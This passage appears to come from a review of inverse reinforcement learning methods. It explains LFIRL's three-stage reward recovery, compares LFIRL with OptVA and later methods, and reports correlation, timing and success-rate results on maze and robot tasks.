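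Stage 1 trains a Q-network so that its slope matches the diffusion policy's slope minus the slope of log μ. Ji and colleagues point out that an arbitrary field of slopes may not belong to any function, and could imply that a is better than b, b better than c, and c better than a. LFIRL avoids this because its network outputs a single number, Q, and LFIRL gets the slopes by differentiating it.

The loss also contains a second term,

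λ max( 0, ξ − Q(x, a) + Q(x, ã) )

which asks the expert's action a to score at least ξ higher than a nearby disturbed action ã. The model does not imply this. In the example, Q(2) exceeds Q(2.1) by only 0.02, and an expert that sometimes chooses 2.5 does not prefer it to 2.4. The default ξ = 1 can therefore distort the slopes. The choice also matters in practice. Success in the smallest maze fell from 0.98 to 0.57 with ξ = 0.5 and to 0.61 with ξ = 2.

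The next task is to find V, which is ε times the logarithm of the average of exp(Q/ε) under μ. Chen and colleagues avoid computing the logarithm of an average by minimising

average over μ of [ exp((Q − V)/ε) − (Q − V)/ε − 1 ]

This loss is strictly convex in V(x), and its slope is zero exactly when exp((Q − V)/ε) averages 1, which is the condition that defines V. If Q is 0 or 1 with equal probability and ε = 1, the minimum is at about V = 0.62. Random samples give unbiased estimates of this loss, whereas OptVA takes the logarithm of a sample average, which is biased. One value network can also learn from all states at once, so it does not need many samples from each one.

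A similar substitution would work in OptVA, where the term log G equals the minimum over c of c − 1 + exp(−c)G. Fitting c as a second function of the current state would remove the bias, and the loss would remain convex in the weights of both functions if their basis functions were fixed.

LFIRL's value network has two problems. The average of Q covers all the actions that μ might take, but the Q-network was trained only near the expert's actions. The states used to fit V come from μ's trajectories, but the later stages also need V at the expert's next states, which μ, a random policy, may rarely reach. Drawing random actions at the expert's states would help with the second problem, because the loss for V needs no next states.

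**Stage 2** chooses an offset b(x) for each state. Adding it to Q leaves the slopes unchanged but changes the reward, which becomes

Q(x, a) + b(x) − α[ V(x') + b(x') ]

LFIRL trains a network for b to make the squares of these rewards small, with a penalty on b², and to push Q + b towards zero at terminal states. It then refits V to the new Q. In principle, V rises by exactly b(x), so the refit corrects only approximation errors.

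Stage 2 is a normalisation that selects small rewards. If μ is uniform and α = 0.9, an expert who receives 1.47 for leaving a state and −0.82 for staying leaves 80% of the time, and so does an expert who receives 0.02 and −0.96. Minimising the average squared reward over the expert's own moves selects the second pair, regardless of which pair is true. The terminal value is zero in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell which pair is true.

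**Stage 3** trains a reward network by least squares to predict Q(x, a) − αV(x') from the state and action, using the corrected Q and V. When the same action can lead to several next states, the regression averages over them, so LFIRL does not need the transition probabilities. The program also clips extreme targets.

### Reward scores and running time

Chen and colleagues tested LFIRL on three mazes, a robot arm performing kitchen tasks, a robot hand turning a pen, and Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They compared it with eight earlier methods: AIRL, IQ-Learn, DIFO, DRAIL, CLARE, ValueDICE, and the online and offline versions of maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning. All results are averages over five runs. The correlations below are between LFIRL's rewards and the true rewards, and the times include training the diffusion policy.

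| Task | Correlation of rewards | Correlation of reward ranks | LFIRL, hours | Fastest other method, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 1.38 |
| Medium maze | 0.76 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 2.65 |
| Large maze | 0.84 | 0.87 | 1.80 | 3.05 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.87 | 3.33 |
| Push-T | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Pen | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.71 | 3.79 |

LFIRL had the highest correlations for both rewards and their ranks on five of the six tasks. Its averages were 0.77 for rewards and 0.85 for ranks, compared with 0.69 and 0.76 for the best averages among the other methods. Chen and colleagues describe the speedup as two to three times. The unrounded figures range from 1.7 to 3.2, or from 2.1 to 4.9 if a trained diffusion policy is already available.

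The method saves time by training each part once instead of alternating between reward and policy. However, its output is a reward, so using it in a new environment still requires solving the forward problem there. In the original environment, the diffusion policy is already a controller.

A high correlation did not always lead to good control. Policies trained on the recovered rewards reached the goal in 98% of attempts in the small maze, but only 39% in the medium one and 31% in the large one. Long mazes are also hard for the forward learner, so the reward may not be the only cause of the lower success rates. Correlation ignores the reward's scale and average, and it may barely change when the reward is wrong at a few important junctions.

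The recovered reward also depends on the reference policy, as OptV's values depend on the passive dynamics. In a simulated hopping task, a Gaussian reference led to a score of 3,868 and a uniform one to 3,414. In a swimming task, the Gaussian reference scored lower, at 208 against 285. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations alone are not enough to separate an unknown reference policy from the reward. Performance also fell when they halved or quartered the number of demonstrations.

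### What remains of OptVA

| Method | What the observer must know or collect | Needs recorded actions? | Convex with fixed bases? | Largest test in its own paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptVA | Passive dynamics | No | Yes | 2 state variables |
| Li and Burdick's method | Transition probabilities at visited states | Yes | Yes | 38 state variables |
| Control-Lyapunov method (2021) | Dynamics and target state | No | No | 2 state variables |
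| GenPQR | Reward normalisation | Yes | Yes, at each step | 5 state variables |
| LFIRL | Reference policy and trajectories from it | Yes | Yes, at each stage after the diffusion policy | Simulated robot arm and hand |

Later methods have kept OptVA's practice of fitting values before rewards more than the rest of its design. Li and Burdick, GenPQR and LFIRL all obtain the reward from the Bellman equation without repeatedly solving a forward problem. LFIRL also keeps the exponential policy built around a known reference, and it partly keeps the convexity. Its losses for Q, V, b and r are all convex in the weights when the bases are fixed, but not when its networks learn the bases.

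The newer methods use neural networks instead of adjustable Gaussians, and random initialisation instead of K-means starting positions. GenPQR and LFIRL also use recorded transitions instead of known dynamics, so they avoid OptVA's integral over next states but need recorded actions. OptVA can learn from an animal's path or a motion-capture recording without knowing the muscle forces, if its model of the passive dynamics is accurate.

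The methods also differ in how they choose a reward. OptVA narrows the choice by relying on known passive dynamics and a state-only cost. GenPQR requires the user to supply a normalisation, while LFIRL has one built into its second stage.

None of these later papers tested OptVA on the same task, so their results do not show which method is more accurate when the passive dynamics are known and data are scarce. Ten Gaussian bases have far fewer parameters to fit than a network, which should help in a small problem. For a robot hand with recorded actions and no reliable model, LFIRL is more practical because OptVA would need that model and an integral over many dimensions.
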